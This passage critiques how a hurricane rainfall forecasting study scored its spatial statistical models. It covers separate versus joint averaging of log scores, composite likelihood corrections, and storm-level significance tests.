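A simplified example shows the effect of separate averaging. Suppose a storm's errors are either smooth or rough, and a hierarchical model gives each possibility a probability of one half, while a rival model assumes they are smooth. The storm covers 15 watersheds, the average in this study, and each watershed's data fit the right description 20 nats better than the wrong one. Given the description, the watersheds are independent.

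If the whole storm is smooth, the rival leads the hierarchical model by log 2 = 0.69 nats on the joint score, or odds of 2 to 1. With separate averaging, the hierarchical model loses 0.69 nats in every watershed, so the rival's lead grows to 10.4 nats, or odds of 32,768 to 1.

Separate averaging can also hide the fact that no single description fits the whole storm. If eight watersheds are smooth and seven are rough, the hierarchical model loses only 10.4 nats under separate averaging, compared with using the right description for each watershed. Its joint score would be about 141 nats lower because of this mismatch.

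A score can use the same θ for all parts of the data without computing the full joint density. *An Efficient Workflow for Modelling High-Dimensional Spatial Extremes* (2022) multiplies the densities of different parts of the held-out data for each simulated θ, then averages the products over θ. This avoids averaging each part separately, but each product is a composite likelihood, which ignores any correlation between parts that remains once θ is known.

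In *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes*, Cooley, Davison and Ribatet (2009) simulated a Gaussian process at 20 locations and multiplied the densities of all the pairs, so each value entered the calculation 19 times. The resulting posterior distributions were "much too concentrated". The hurricane totals do not repeat data in this way, because each grid point belongs to only one watershed, but they do treat dependent watersheds as independent evidence.

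Cooley and colleagues' simplest correction multiplies the log composite likelihood by a constant. They calculate the constant from how much the slope of the log composite likelihood varies between independent replicates. In the hurricane study the replicates are storms, and six storms would give only a rough estimate of the constant.

### What six storms can support

All the watersheds in a storm depend on the same weather forecast, so their score differences tend to rise and fall together. Gilleland, Hering and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing the tests* that most traditional tests for comparing forecasts do not allow for features such as dependence over time. For the hurricane study, the safest approach is to add up the differences within each storm and treat the six storm totals as the data.

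With six storm totals, a t-test at the 5% level requires the average difference to be at least 2.57 standard errors from zero. The common-mean model's lead over the regional model averages 32 nats per storm, so it is significant only if the differences between the models' storm totals have a standard deviation below about 31 nats. If the whole lead came from one storm and the other five were ties, the average would be exactly one standard error from zero, whether the lead was 193 nats or 12,511. Walsh and colleagues did not publish scores for each storm, so readers cannot run this test.

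The scores support modeling spatial dependence. At least one spatial model scored higher than the independent model in every watershed of every storm. Errors in the training storms were also strongly correlated. The score leaves out the dependence between watersheds, and including it would probably widen the gap between the spatial models and the independent one.

The conclusion that storms need different parameters is also secure, mainly because of the results for the 47 training storms. On those storms, the fixed model's log marginal likelihood is −13,044.51, almost 13,000 nats below the common-mean model's. A gap this large implies that the 94 fitted parameters typically differ from a shared value by about 17 times their standard errors. The flat priors cannot explain the gap, because both models have the same number of coefficients with flat priors.

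The evidence against the bias adjustment is weaker. All four adjusted models scored worse than their unadjusted versions, but they were tested on the same six storms, so the four comparisons are not independent. Walsh and colleagues also used the log score to decide to leave the adjustment out, so they seem to have chosen the model partly by its performance on the storms meant for evaluating it.

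The bootstrap model scores 538 nats worse than the common-mean model, which Walsh and colleagues take as evidence that the Bayesian approach is better than using the fitted parameters alone. But the bootstrap model can only reuse one of 47 exact parameter pairs, and when a storm's data determine the parameters very precisely, even the nearest pair may fit badly. Adding a little random variation to each pair would give a fairer comparison.

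The choice between regional and common means remains open. Each coast had only two test storms, so even a correct joint score would probably provide little evidence about regional differences. Computing a joint score would be practical, since fitting the parameters to a training storm already required evaluating that storm's joint density many times and took about two minutes on average. The fitted parameters of the six test storms would be enough to compare these two models using the approximation above.
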